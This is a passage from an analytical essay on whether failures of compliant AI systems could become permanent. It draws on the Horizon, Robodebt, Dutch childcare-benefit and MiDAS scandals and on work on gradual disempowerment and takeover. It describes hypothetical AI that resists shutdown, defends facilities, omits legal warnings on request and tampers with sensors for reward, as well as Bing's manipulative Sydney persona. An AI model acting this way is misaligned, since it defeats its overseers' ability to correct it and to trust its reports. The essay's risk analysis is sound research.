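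The model made certain families more likely to be checked, but the repayment rule caused most of the financial damage. A perfectly fair model would have spread that damage more evenly without reducing it much. People had written the rule, officials applied it, and judges upheld it.

Parents and their lawyer were fighting the authority by 2014. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's legal advisers, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate a group of parents. Her managers did not follow the advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020. The national ombudsman publicly criticised the authority in August 2017. Two journalists and two members of parliament kept asking for documents. In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law, which it had upheld for years.

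A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed ministers, parliament, officials and the courts, and the government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and pays each at least €30,000, which comes to more than €1.2 billion. In 2024, Palmen became the minister responsible for compensating them.

### Where the time went

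| | Horizon | Robodebt | Dutch benefit checks | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Ordinary accounting software | Automated fixed rule | Fixed repayment rule, with machine learning to select cases | Ordinary software with fixed rules |
| Failed assumption | The accounts are always right | Income is the same every fortnight | Parents who cannot prove full payment are owed nothing | Wages are the same every week, and silence means fraud |
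| Start | September 1999 | July 2015 | 2005, with the model from 2013 | October 2013 |
| First known warning | Before launch, by Fujitsu staff | Late 2014, by government lawyers | By 2014, by parents | By late 2014, by claimants |
| Harmful practice stopped | Post Office prosecutions in 2013; court ruling on the accounts in December 2019 | November 2019 | October 2019 | August 2015 |
| Start to stop | About 20 years | 4 years 4 months | About 14 years | 1 year 10 months |
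| People harmed | Over 14,000 compensated; around 1,000 wrongly prosecuted | About 433,000 | More than 40,000 parents, and their children | About 44,000 false findings |
| Compensation | £1,731 million by September 2026 | Refunds, plus A$587 million agreed | At least €30,000 per parent | About $21 million refunded, plus $20 million |
| What remains | A later version of Horizon is still in use | The averaging has ended | The benefit continues under a milder rule | MiDAS stayed in use without automatic fraud findings |

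Detecting the faults took up only a small part of the total delay. In Australia, lawyers advising the government had identified the fault before the scheme began. Fujitsu could have acted on Horizon just as early. Better sensors would not have helped much in either case, because people already had the information and chose not to use it or pass it on.

The best explanation for most of Horizon's twenty years is that those in charge benefited from not correcting it. Admitting that the accounts could be wrong would have called into question every conviction and repayment based on them, and each new prosecution gave the Post Office more to lose. The same explanation fits Robodebt, which ran for a shorter period. The 2015 budget had counted on about A$1.7 billion in savings over five years from welfare compliance measures, and officials who raised the legal problem would have threatened savings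 the government had already announced.

MiDAS is a better example of hidden harm, at least at first. Many of the accused did not see the questions in time, the agency did not check samples of the findings, and a rising number of fraud cases looked like success. The agency also profited. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that its funds had grown from about $3 million to $69 million in little more than a year. But it gave up the automatic findings within about four months of the lawsuit, which suggests that ignorance had mattered more than money until then. The state's financial interest explains the long fight over damages afterwards.

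The Dutch delay fits more than one route. Politicians gained by looking tough on fraud, and officials avoided the embarrassment of reversing themselves. Neither motive applies to the judges, who gained nothing from the rule and believed the law required it. Responsibility was also divided, since the tax authority could point to the court's rulings and the court to the law. Gain to those in charge was probably the largest cause, but this is less certain than in the British and Australian cases.

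In all four cases, the harm continued mainly for reasons other than people being unable to do without the system. Each public body could remove the harmful part and keep the rest. The Post Office could stop prosecuting and still sell stamps with the same software, and Michigan could return fraud decisions to its staff while MiDAS continued to process claims. This made the systems much easier to correct than an AI system whose harm comes from the same behaviour that makes it useful.

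Chin and colleagues point out that one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost it. The Post Office, for example, could have changed how it used Horizon at any time, while a postmaster could neither inspect the records nor refuse to use the software.

### Replacing Horizon

The cost of switching to another system became the main obstacle only after the court had ruled. Seven years later, every post office still uses a version of Horizon. Williams first assumed that the current version, which dates from 2017, was much more reliable than its predecessors, but he now thinks that assumption may not be wholly justified, given evidence from Fujitsu and postmasters who use it.

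The Post Office had tried to leave Fujitsu before. It once planned to divide the work among IBM, Atos, Verizon and others, but abandoned the plan and paid IBM millions of pounds, a former insider told Computer Weekly. It then tried to build its own replacement for Horizon. Government reviewers rated that project "currently unachievable" after its budget grew from £180 million to £1.1 billion and its schedule slipped by up to five years, according to Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued*. The Post Office dropped the project in 2025, as TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* reports.

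Meanwhile, it kept renewing Fujitsu's contract. The latest extension, which runs to 31 March 2027, costs £41 million. At that price, the £1.1 billion budget for the replacement would have paid for almost 27 more years. The two sums cover different things, but the comparison helps explain why renewing for one more year kept looking cheaper.

The Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025) explains why it kept Horizon. The system combines banking, government services, mail, retail and other financial services in a single program written in outdated versions of programming languages. No other product meets all the Post Office's needs without a lot of extra development, and a sudden change would disrupt branches and risk losing data and know-how. The Post Office had a reason to emphasize these difficulties, because it could extend the contract without competition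 only by arguing that changing supplier was impractical, but the failed attempts to replace Horizon suggest that they are real.

Procurement law did little to stop the renewals from adding up. It limits an extension of this kind to half the value of the original contract, but the limit applies to each change separately, and this one came to 4.8 per cent. The total has reached £2.479 billion, nearly three times the original £847 million.

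The Post Office chose new suppliers in May 2026. Under the Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme*, the consulting firm Accenture will take over running Horizon from Fujitsu and then help build its successor. OneView Commerce (2026) signed a £141 million contract in August for the new till system, and a third company, Escher, will supply software for setting up individual transactions. The Post Office promises in *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* to introduce the system in phases, but it is still working out the timetable. Fujitsu may have to stay 6 to 12 months beyond March 2027. Horizon will remain in use after Fujitsu leaves, because Accenture will run it until the new system replaces it.

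Fujitsu has had little financial reason to hurry. By July 2026 it had paid no compensation directly to postmasters, although it was discussing a contribution with the government, according to LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout*. Taxpayers have paid the compensation instead. Fujitsu has voluntarily stopped seeking new government customers but still bids for work from existing ones.

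Compensation also had to start from scratch, through several separate schemes that Williams criticised for delay and unfairness. He recommended a permanent public body to design and run such schemes whenever the state has wronged people. This body would speed up compensation, the last step of correction, whichever system fails next.

### Harms with nobody to complain

All four harms came to light, and courts, journalists, auditors and victims largely stopped them, even though the systems had powerful defenders and the victims had little money. In two cases, the highest courts or ministers sided with the system for years. The four outcomes support the view that society will catch and correct harmful AI.

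But any list of famous scandals leaves out the harms that nobody noticed. Suppose that 100 systems do serious harm. The victims of 40 can tell that they have been wronged, and people correct 36 of those systems. The victims of the other 60 cannot tell, and people discover and correct only 3. The public then knows of 43 harmful systems, of which 39, or 91 per cent, have been corrected, while the true rate across all 100 is 39 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the gap appears whenever visible harms are easier to correct than invisible ones.

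A list of scandals also leaves out the quickest corrections, because nobody holds an inquiry when an office notices a bad rule in its software and changes it within a week. Faulty software therefore doesn't typically take anything like twenty years to correct.

The victims of all four systems had an unusual advantage: each received a demand for money or an accusation of dishonesty, and many could be certain it was false. Horizon's bugs could create false gains as well as false losses, but a postmaster whose accounts showed £500 too much had no debt to dispute and little reason to hire a lawyer. The campaign, the court case and the compensation schemes all arose from the losses.

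In the Dutch case, too, parents could see that the tax authority wanted its money back, but not that a model had given them a high risk score or that citizenship had counted towards it. The data protection authority found this out only because it could demand the model's documentation. In the four cases, machine learning was the part victims were least able to see for themselves.

The faults in Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program, stayed hidden for much longer than Horizon's. Some postmasters used Capture between 1992 and 2000, but investigators did not conclude until 2024 that it had probably caused false shortfalls (Lloyd, 2026, *Post Office scandal*). By then the Post Office could not easily reconstruct events. It told Computer Weekly that it lacked a complete picture after some 30 years and several changes to its data storage. People had looked into Capture because Horizon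 had become notorious, and without that scandal its users might never have learned that the program could be to blame.

In October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation into other software from before Horizon. Searches like this are among the few ways to learn how many harms are missing from a list of scandals. An investigator could go further and choose systems at random, including some that nobody has complained about, then compare their decisions with independent records. If few of them were harmful, the optimistic reading of the four cases would be much stronger.

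### If AI did the checking and the judging

People corrected these systems, and AI may come to do much of the work those people did. Victims would still know the facts of their own cases, as Bates knew that he had not taken the money, whatever the computer recorded. But he needed someone to weigh his word against the record, and in all four cases the people who should have done that believed the record at first.

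MiDAS's findings were wrong about twice as often when no person took part, although some of the difference may be because staff handled different kinds of cases. Findings that involved staff were still wrong 44 per cent of the time. Human judgment is not a reliable safeguard if it starts from the same data and the same assumption as the system.

English judges and juries convicted hundreds of innocent postmasters, and the highest Dutch administrative court upheld a ruinous rule for years. An AI judge might have done no worse in a typical case. But people who broke with the usual rulings corrected the errors. Carney, for example, read the law differently from the department, and a High Court judge examined Horizon's faults in detail. If copies of one model decided every case, they would probably all make the same mistake. AI reviewers of scientific papers already repeat each other's criticisms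 far more often than human reviewers do.

AI could find patterns better than people. Computer Weekly investigated only after it received a second letter, four years after the first. A program that searched every complaint to every newspaper, helpline and MP might have connected the two men much sooner, along with hundreds of other postmasters. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry disclosed more than 2.28 million pages of documents to the parties. One person reading 500 pages a day would need over twelve years to read them all, while an AI system could search them in days.

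An AI auditor is useful only if it has evidence that the audited system lacks. An auditor of Robodebt that had only the annual income and the averaging rule would have confirmed the department's arithmetic, and it would have needed payslips to find the mistake. An auditor of Horizon would have needed cash counts and bank records as well as Horizon's own accounts, and the authority to request them. The Post Office would have been unlikely to grant that authority, so the auditor would have had to work for a court, a regulator or the postmasters.

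Insiders are harder to replace. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, spoke publicly in 2015 about the company's ability to change branch accounts remotely, and later gave evidence in court. Australian lawyers and Palmen wrote down their objections, which investigators eventually found. AI systems in these jobs might have kept more complete records. But a compliant system could also have left the legal problem out of its advice when its managers asked it to, and investigators would then have had no written warning to find. Public bodies could guard against this by storing such advice, and the instructions that produced it, where managers cannot delete them and an outside auditor can read them.

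## Whether these failures can become permanent

People eventually stopped the harm that Horizon did, though it took them about twenty years. A failure of this kind becomes an existential catastrophe only if people never correct it, or correct it too late to restore what they have lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives two conditions for the permanent disempowerment of people who are still alive. They must have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of ever regaining it. Dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to either. Elections and parliaments might also continue after people have lost meaningful influence, so their survival would not prove that people were still in charge.

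An obstacle merely delays the correction of a failure if people's yearly chance of overcoming it stays the same, however small. If that chance is 2 per cent, they have an 87 per cent chance of correcting the failure within a century, and given long enough they almost certainly will. If the yearly chance instead starts at 2 per cent and halves every ten years, there is a 67 per cent chance that they never correct the failure, even though the yearly chance never reaches zero. An argument for permanence therefore has to identify something that keeps lowering the chance of correction, or some damage during the delay that nobody can repair.

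### Clarke's argument without opposition

The four routes could reinforce one another and make correction less likely. A proxy hides a system's harm while organisations build on the system. By the time people recognise the harm, staff have lost their skills, replacement costs more, and the companies that profit have more money to spend on influencing regulators. Each year of delay makes correction harder. But switching costs may level off, and the harm may eventually grow large enough to justify paying them.

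Clarke is inconsistent about which mechanisms make the failure permanent. The essay's summary names two, dependence and the AI systems' opposition to being corrected. But when introducing opposition, Clarke treats all the other mechanisms, including dependence, as making correction slower and harder. Clarke suggests that people might eventually accept the burden of relearning old skills and make a proper attempt at a fix, but says the AI systems would oppose them. On this reading, only opposition makes the failure permanent. Christiano later took a similar view. A commenter on his essay quotes him as saying that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in".

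Clarke thinks more general AI systems might fight shutdown, cut funding for research into their replacements or undermine the leaders of a reform movement. Compliant systems do none of this, but they still leave the milder kind of opposition, in which good indicators hide the problem. Clarke cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who claims that algorithms recommending online content make users' views more extreme because people with extreme views click more predictably. Such an algorithm would obey an order to stop, but it might also change the views of the people who would have to give the order, which could keep lowering the chance of correction without any resistance. Evidence that algorithms change people's views this way on a large scale is weak, and the three-month experiment on Facebook's reshared posts found no measurable effect on political opinions.

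Dependence is also easier to escape if the system is compliant, because people can order it to help. A country that has closed its medical schools could have its AI doctors teach students, and keep the AI doctors working until the students qualify. This would ease the shortage of human teachers that makes a shrunken profession slow to recover. The plan would fail if the AI doctors taught their own mistakes and nobody could recognise them, or if nobody ever gave the order.

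*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which dependence becomes irreversible. The model assumes that people need some capability to learn more, that they learn only by practising, and that they forget what they don't use. Under these assumptions, society can settle into either a skilled state or a dependent one, and it shifts abruptly into dependence once AI capability passes about 0.85. In the model, people keep most of their capability if they do 20 per cent of tasks without AI, and occasional AI failures strengthen their skills.

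A simpler version with invented numbers shows how much irreversibility depends on people's choices. Let *h* be people's skill, from 0 to 1, and *p* the share of tasks they do themselves. Each year, skill grows by 0.5 × *p* × *h* × (1 − *h*) through practice and shrinks by 0.04 × (1 − *p*) × *h* through disuse.

| Share of tasks people do themselves | Level at which skill settles |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 |
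| 20% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 0.28 |
| Less than about 7.4% | 0 |

In the model, skill that fell all the way to zero could never recover, because growth is multiplied by *h*. If skill had fallen only to 0.001 and people went back to doing all the tasks themselves, it would reach 0.5 in about fourteen years. Skill stays near zero only as long as people keep leaving the work to AI. In reality, people might recover even a skill they had lost completely, since people once invented every skill without a teacher, and they would now have books, recordings and a compliant AI to learn from.

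*The enrichment paradox* also cites the Polish colonoscopy study as evidence that AI erodes skill. That evidence is doubtful because the later Norwegian trial found no clear lasting loss.

### Three historical precedents

Clarke looks for earlier cases in which similar pressures led to lock-in, and calls them "far from decisive evidence" about AI. The cases differ in what made the outcome last.

| Precedent | What delayed correction | What made the outcome last | Did it need an opponent? |
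|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Short-term profit, lobbying, scientific uncertainty | Physical changes to the climate | No |
| The spread of farming | Competition between communities | Larger populations and lost skills | Partly |
| The colonisation of New Zealand | Each tribe's need for guns, and early gains from trade | Broken agreements, confiscation and war | Yes |

Climate change is the closest example of permanent damage that arose without resistance. Electricity companies profited from burning fossil fuels, and a company that stopped alone would have lost business. Five oil companies spent €251 million lobbying the European Union from 2010. Scientists did not reach a consensus that human emissions were responsible until the 1990s. These factors only delayed action. The harm lasts because the climate system can't be returned to its earlier state on command. A compliant AI system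 could do lasting harm in the same way, for example by managing a region's groundwater for crop yields until salt water ruined it.

Farming shows that a whole society can become unable to return to its old way of life. Competition was part of the reason. Farming communities grew larger and displaced the foragers around them, and any community that gave up farming would have risked being conquered. But because farming eventually supported cities, medicine and much longer lives, it is a precedent for permanent dependence, not for permanent harm.

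Clarke considers the British colonisation of New Zealand a fairly close analogy to failure by AI, and Rohin Shah agreed. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. British traders sold them guns and tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, so each chief had good reason to trade. Around 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 per cent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money, or less than three cents a hectare. Once they had settled, they broke agreements about land, confiscated more of it and fought the Māori who resisted. By 1872 the British had much of the power over the country's future.

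The Māori lost that power to people who wanted their land and fought to keep it, so the case is weak evidence about AI systems that accept every order to stop. In a closer parallel, a company or government could take the role of the British, using obedient AI to gain control gradually and then refusing to give it back. Even the Māori loss was partly reversible. Since 1975 the Waitangi Tribunal has investigated Māori claims against the government, and later settlements have returned some land and money.

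### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the chance of correction might keep falling even if no AI system resists. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people control them deliberately, for instance by voting, and partly because these institutions need people to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI takes over the work, institutions can drift away from what people want, and people have less power to bring them back.

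In the economy, workers can strike and consumers can refuse to buy. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies that replace workers with AI may outcompete those that don't. People may also stop training for a job years before AI can do it, because they expect the job to disappear. The resulting shortage of workers would give employers another reason to automate.

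People could get richer while losing influence. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages. If it grows to 1,000 units while labour's share falls to 12 per cent, wages double to 120. If the share then falls to 3 per cent, wages are only 30, half their original level. Kulveit and colleagues call it *relative disempowerment* when people keep their wealth but lose economic influence, and *absolute disempowerment* when they struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could come sooner if AI operations can outbid people for land and energy, driving up prices.

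If AI systems are compliant, however, people still own the other 970 units, directly or through companies. Kulveit and colleagues reply that some AI systems might effectively own themselves, and that owning capital doesn't guarantee lasting power. They cite England's landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost it to other people. On its own, the economic argument is a better reason to expect a few owners to gain power over everyone else than to expect humanity as a whole to lose it.

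The argument about culture is that ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its communities tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. If AI systems write, select and spread most of what people read, a harmful idea could survive without benefiting anyone. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, and developers now usually adjust their models to prevent this behaviour, so correction worked in this case.

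States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. Governments must also avoid alienating their own police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. AI systems could replace these police and soldiers and predict protests.

A compliant system makes this last problem worse because it obeys whoever has the authority to command it. A ruler with an army of obedient AI systems no longer has to persuade thousands of soldiers to carry out an unjust order. The people who want correction may have no way to give the AI orders, even though it resists nothing.

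People might keep their influence even after institutions stop needing their work. Pensioners no longer do paid work or serve in the army, yet many democracies look after them well, partly because they vote. But pensioners also have working relatives, and younger voters expect to grow old. Norway has remained a democracy while growing rich from oil, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs workers, soldiers and taxes. These examples suggest that strong institutions can survive when people lose some bargaining power, but no country has yet had a state that needs almost nobody, so we don't know whether they would survive that.

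### How the losses reinforce one another

Using one institution to repair another could create new problems. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make citizens depend on the state just as the state was ceasing to depend on them. Similarly, a government that regulated AI-made news to protect the public would gain power over what the public believed. Companies could meanwhile use their profits to influence laws and opinion. If these effects are strong enough, the chance of correction could keep falling.

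People may also hand over decisions in small steps. Sharma and colleagues expect that people working alone will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI directly. If the people in those teams defer too much to the AI, the teams' work may express values that none of their members holds, and the teams may still win because they are more efficient. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice gains power as fast as its user stops second-guessing it. Checking before launch that no single answer can do much harm therefore misses the danger.

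These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured how strong they are. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a scale of human agency from 0 to 1, but does not settle how to count influence that a few people hold and everyone else has lost. Without an agreed measure, people could disagree for years about whether disempowerment had begun.

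Kulveit and colleagues do not think the outcome is inevitable. They recommend measuring human influence, keeping people in charge of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and building AI delegates that represent people's interests. But they admit that limits on AI would probably be temporary. Limits reduce economic gains, so companies have reason to evade them, and countries that adopt them may fall behind countries that don't.

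### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) tells a story in which this process ends in human extinction. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies begin trading mostly with one another, too fast for people to follow, and form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so regulators struggle to show that anyone has suffered harm. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are dangerous, it is too late to stop the companies. They then use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

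Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating to keep up instead of being left behind. Each version ends the same way because competition drives it. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Shutting down one company or realigning one AI system might therefore change little, because another would take its place.

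The story is less clear about why people cannot stop the web. In the first version, the companies' facilities are "well-defended" and people depend on them for basic needs. If AI systems defend the facilities, this version involves resistance from AI. In the version with automated banks, governments could shut the web down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive. That dependence could be enough to prevent a shutdown, even if every machine had a working off switch.

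It is harder to explain why companies whose AI served their shareholders would go on to destroy the oxygen supply. These companies could be just as automated and trade just as quickly, but their shareholders need oxygen. Competition could still cause the damage if each company gained from polluting while everyone shared the harm. But people have often regulated pollution before it killed them. Extinction would require governments everywhere to keep failing to stop the pollution, even after the damage had become obvious.

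Rivalry between armed forces might be a stronger obstacle. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a country that cannot remove AI from its military without being outmatched. The country reaches this point through many small decisions that each seem sensible. The Pentagon's removal of Claude fits only part of this description, because the Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI instead of trying to do without AI. The rivalry can continue without any AI system resisting, although two governments could end it by agreement if each could check what the other was doing.

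### Collapse after many small harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another way failures could become permanent. Under its *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which humanity can't recover. The shock could be modest, because failures spread from one weakened system to the next. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, a sudden large event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, causes extinction or irreversible decline.

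The smaller harms include manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. AI systems can cause these harms without resisting correction. Suppose a country's banks, hospitals and power companies all keep faulty AI systems because replacing them is too expensive. Each could survive an isolated failure, but a long power cut might stop payments, close hospitals and leave the power companies unable to pay for repairs. If people had corrected the systems earlier, the power cut might have lasted only a day.

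In this scenario, a collapse would probably switch off many of the faulty systems, so its permanence depends on whether people could rebuild. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and European society recovered over the following generations. A modern collapse could be worse, since more people depend on complex supply chains and fewer know how to grow food. Still, the accumulative hypothesis explains how a severe crisis could begin better than it explains why nobody would ever recover from it.

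### Using AI to undo the damage

Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's essay, argued that a long period of partial failure would be unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse problems such as Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to reverse such problems, they would go on to lose almost all control. He expected the world to end up near one extreme or the other. He could also imagine a patchwork in which AI takes over the United States and China while Japan's AI and robot army remain under human control.

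Shah similarly expected people to solve the problem of flawed proxies by default. To him, Christiano's story seemed to assume that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now, even though people could use better AI to improve it. AI already finds real faults that human experts miss, as the trial with scientific papers showed.

The commenter SoerenMind replied that fairly well-aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when people asked them to solve alignment. Suppose a city wants to replace reported satisfaction with a better measure of policing, and asks an AI trained on human approval to design one. The AI may propose a measure that officials like but that has the same blind spot as the old one. The officials would believe they had fixed the problem and stop looking for it. If they used similar AI systems to check the new measure, those systems might all approve it for the same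 reason.

SoerenMind thought AI help was most likely to work when people could check the solutions it produced. But supervising AI would have been fairly easy in those cases anyway, so Shulman's remedy would work best where it was least needed. This objection is overstated if checking a solution is much easier than finding it. The city's officials might never think of comparing police reports with hospital records of assault injuries, but once an AI suggested it, they could make the comparison themselves. AI could help people correct many failures this way, though it would help less with questions such as whether a school system prepares children for a good life.

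Shulman was arguing about systems that could seize power, and his argument is stronger if AI is compliant. Obedient AI can't take complete control for itself, and people can repeatedly order it to help with a repair. If one repair goes badly, people can try another as long as some of them have independent evidence and the authority to do so. The danger is greatest if every AI helping with repairs has the same fault and nobody has kept another way to check.

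### Slow adoption and public opposition

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to have time to adapt. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan treats developing new methods, building products on them and adopting those products as separate stages, and says a capable model is still far from being a useful product. Because each stage takes time, a laboratory breakthrough doesn't change the whole economy at once. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that superintelligence, as people usually picture it, is an incoherent idea. Their main recommended protection against catastrophe is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm.

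Adoption can be fast, as it was at the software company that He and colleagues studied. Software is unusually easy to automate, though, and hospitals and courts will probably move more slowly. A slower pace gives people more time to compare AI's results with those of older methods while some colleagues still know how to use those methods.

Slow change can also make a problem easier to ignore. Clarke points out that if AI develops too quickly, the first serious warning may come too late, but if it develops too slowly, people may miss the warnings or fail to act on them. Climate change has been slow, and companies and governments spent much of the available time delaying. Electricity became impossible to give up even though it was a normal technology, so slow adoption does not prevent dependence. Slow adoption helps mostly if people use the time to look for hidden harm and preserve other ways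 of working.

Resilience measures such as backup power, paper procedures and local food stocks address Kasirzadeh's scenario more directly, because they could stop one failure from spreading, whatever caused it. They help less with harm that never produces a crisis. For example, AI-run schools could slowly teach children less without ever triggering a country's emergency plans, however good those plans were.

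Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group picture societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Their scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it down. People react to what they expect a technology to do as well as to what it has done, just as customers who expect a bank to fail may rush to withdraw their money. Workers who expected AI to make them powerless might strike, change governments or attack data centres long before they lost the ability to do so. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society like this, which the expectation of powerful AI could cause before the AI exists.

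This criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss why people might fail to organise. But they do not estimate how strong the opposition would be, so they can't show that the chance of correction would keep falling. Countries would also adopt AI at different speeds. Those that used less of it could preserve human skills and give other countries a point of comparison, unless stronger neighbours overwhelmed them as farmers overwhelmed foragers.

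Opposition doesn't always favour correction. Jedlička lists attachment to AI as a social force alongside the tendency to rebel against pressure. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, protesters wanted it back. A serious conflict over AI could also weaken the institutions needed to correct it. Jedlička's argument gives good reason to doubt that people would slide smoothly into powerlessness, but it doesn't show that they would succeed in stopping the slide.

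### What permanence requires if AI obeys

According to Chin and colleagues, the philosopher Bales thinks AI could disempower people in three ways. It could exercise power over them, leave them unable to get what they need, or become the main influence on humanity's future. Only the first clearly requires AI to act against people. The other two could happen with compliant systems, but they would be permanent only under further conditions.

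Irreparable damage alone can make a failure permanent. If a compliant system helps cause human extinction, or ruins the soil and water that people need to survive, it no longer matters whether it would have obeyed an order to stop. Such damage is more likely when the harm is hidden, because people take longer to detect it. Dependence on the system or difficulty replacing it can then delay their response. The damage must also be worldwide, or survivors elsewhere could recover.

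A small group could also make the loss permanent by using obedient AI to hold on to power. The group would have to control the economy and the means of force so completely that it no longer needed anyone else's cooperation. Past dictators have often fallen when soldiers refused their orders, and compliant machines would remove that danger. The group would still have to avoid fatal quarrels, settle who would succeed its leaders, and defeat or outlast its foreign rivals. If it managed all this, most of humanity could lose its influence for good, because the rulers would resist any attempt to correct the AI systems even if the systems themselves did not.

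People could fail to notice a problem indefinitely only if the failure were nearly universal. Every country would have to use AI systems with the same blind spot, and people would have to lose the records, skills and independent measures that could reveal it. Even then, a later generation might rediscover the problem. A permanent failure is more plausible if AI also shapes what people want, so that each generation is less inclined to ask for anything different. Competition can sustain a known harm for as long as rivals cannot reach a verifiable agreement, but it doesn't explain why they would never reach one.

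People can still correct a failure in AI systems they depend on and would find hard to replace, as long as they keep the authority to command the systems, some independent way to judge them, and enough time and resources to rebuild. Suppose a democracy discovers after sixty years that its AI-run schools have taught children to pass tests but not to reason. Few adults remember another way to teach. The government can still compare different methods in randomly chosen schools, order the AI to help train teachers, and keep the old system running until it finds a method that works. The repair might take another forty years and could not give earlier pupils the schooling they missed as children, but their grandchildren could learn to reason.

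## How much catastrophic risk these failures carry on their own

AI systems that accept every order to stop could still contribute to an existential catastrophe. Uncorrected failures could kill everyone, or leave people alive but without lasting influence over the future. They could also weaken society so much that it fails to prevent a war, stop a terrorist or contain another AI system that resists correction. These outcomes have different probabilities, but most published estimates combine at least two of them.

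### Direct causes and contributing factors

Suppose, using invented numbers, that war, misuse of AI and resisting AI together have a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century if people can correct the AI systems they rely on, and a 14 per cent chance if they can't. If both situations are equally likely, the overall chance is 12 per cent. Two of those 12 points come from uncorrected failures, but anyone who sorted catastrophes by immediate cause would attribute all 12 to war, misuse or resistance. If the failures also had a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by themselves, their indirect effect would be four times as large as their direct one.

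These failures could contribute to catastrophes indirectly. A compliant AI monitor that has learned to ignore a certain kind of activity could fail to notice an AI system that resists correction. A country whose hospitals can no longer operate with paper records would lose more lives in a cyberattack. A government that can't do without its military AI might keep using it in a crisis, even after finding that it misjudges threats.

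Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes first-order effects from second-order effects, which are the unintended consequences of the first. For example, AI might cause mass unemployment, which might then cause political breakdown. Chin notes that researchers often neglect second-order effects. The paper also treats gradual and sudden loss of control as separate catastrophic risks. It describes how each could happen but does not estimate how likely either is.

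It can be hard to agree on which events count as contributing factors. In a comment on Christiano's 2019 essay, Wei Dai listed five further ways AI could go badly. Christiano agreed that two of them would make his own scenario worse, including one in which AI-run companies merge until a single AI controls a country's economy. He classed AI-powered propaganda that drives everyone insane as a different problem, because it could happen even if developers had built AI that tries to do what its users want. Wei Dai replied that such propaganda was an extreme case of optimising what is easy to measure, which would make flawed proxies responsible for the harm.

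### Extinction without resistance

Anyone who argues that a failure would kill everyone has to explain why attempts to intervene, adapt and survive would all fail, even though people live in many places and circumstances. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore treats extinction separately from irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and does not estimate the probability of any of them. Extinction is even harder to explain if the AI is compliant, because survivors with authority over it could order it to stop.

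Christiano did not expect badly chosen goals alone to make AI kill everyone. In his 2019 comments, he attributed that danger to inner alignment failures, in which a system learns goals in training that differ from the one it was trained on. Such a system may have reason to resist correction, so most of this danger lies outside the four routes.

Carl Shulman pointed out that Christiano had described how an AI judged by video might tamper with the camera instead of improving the world. Christiano replied that most ways of corrupting a sensor involve intermediate stages, where a weaker AI could recognise hints of tampering and give the system a low reward. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but quite late.

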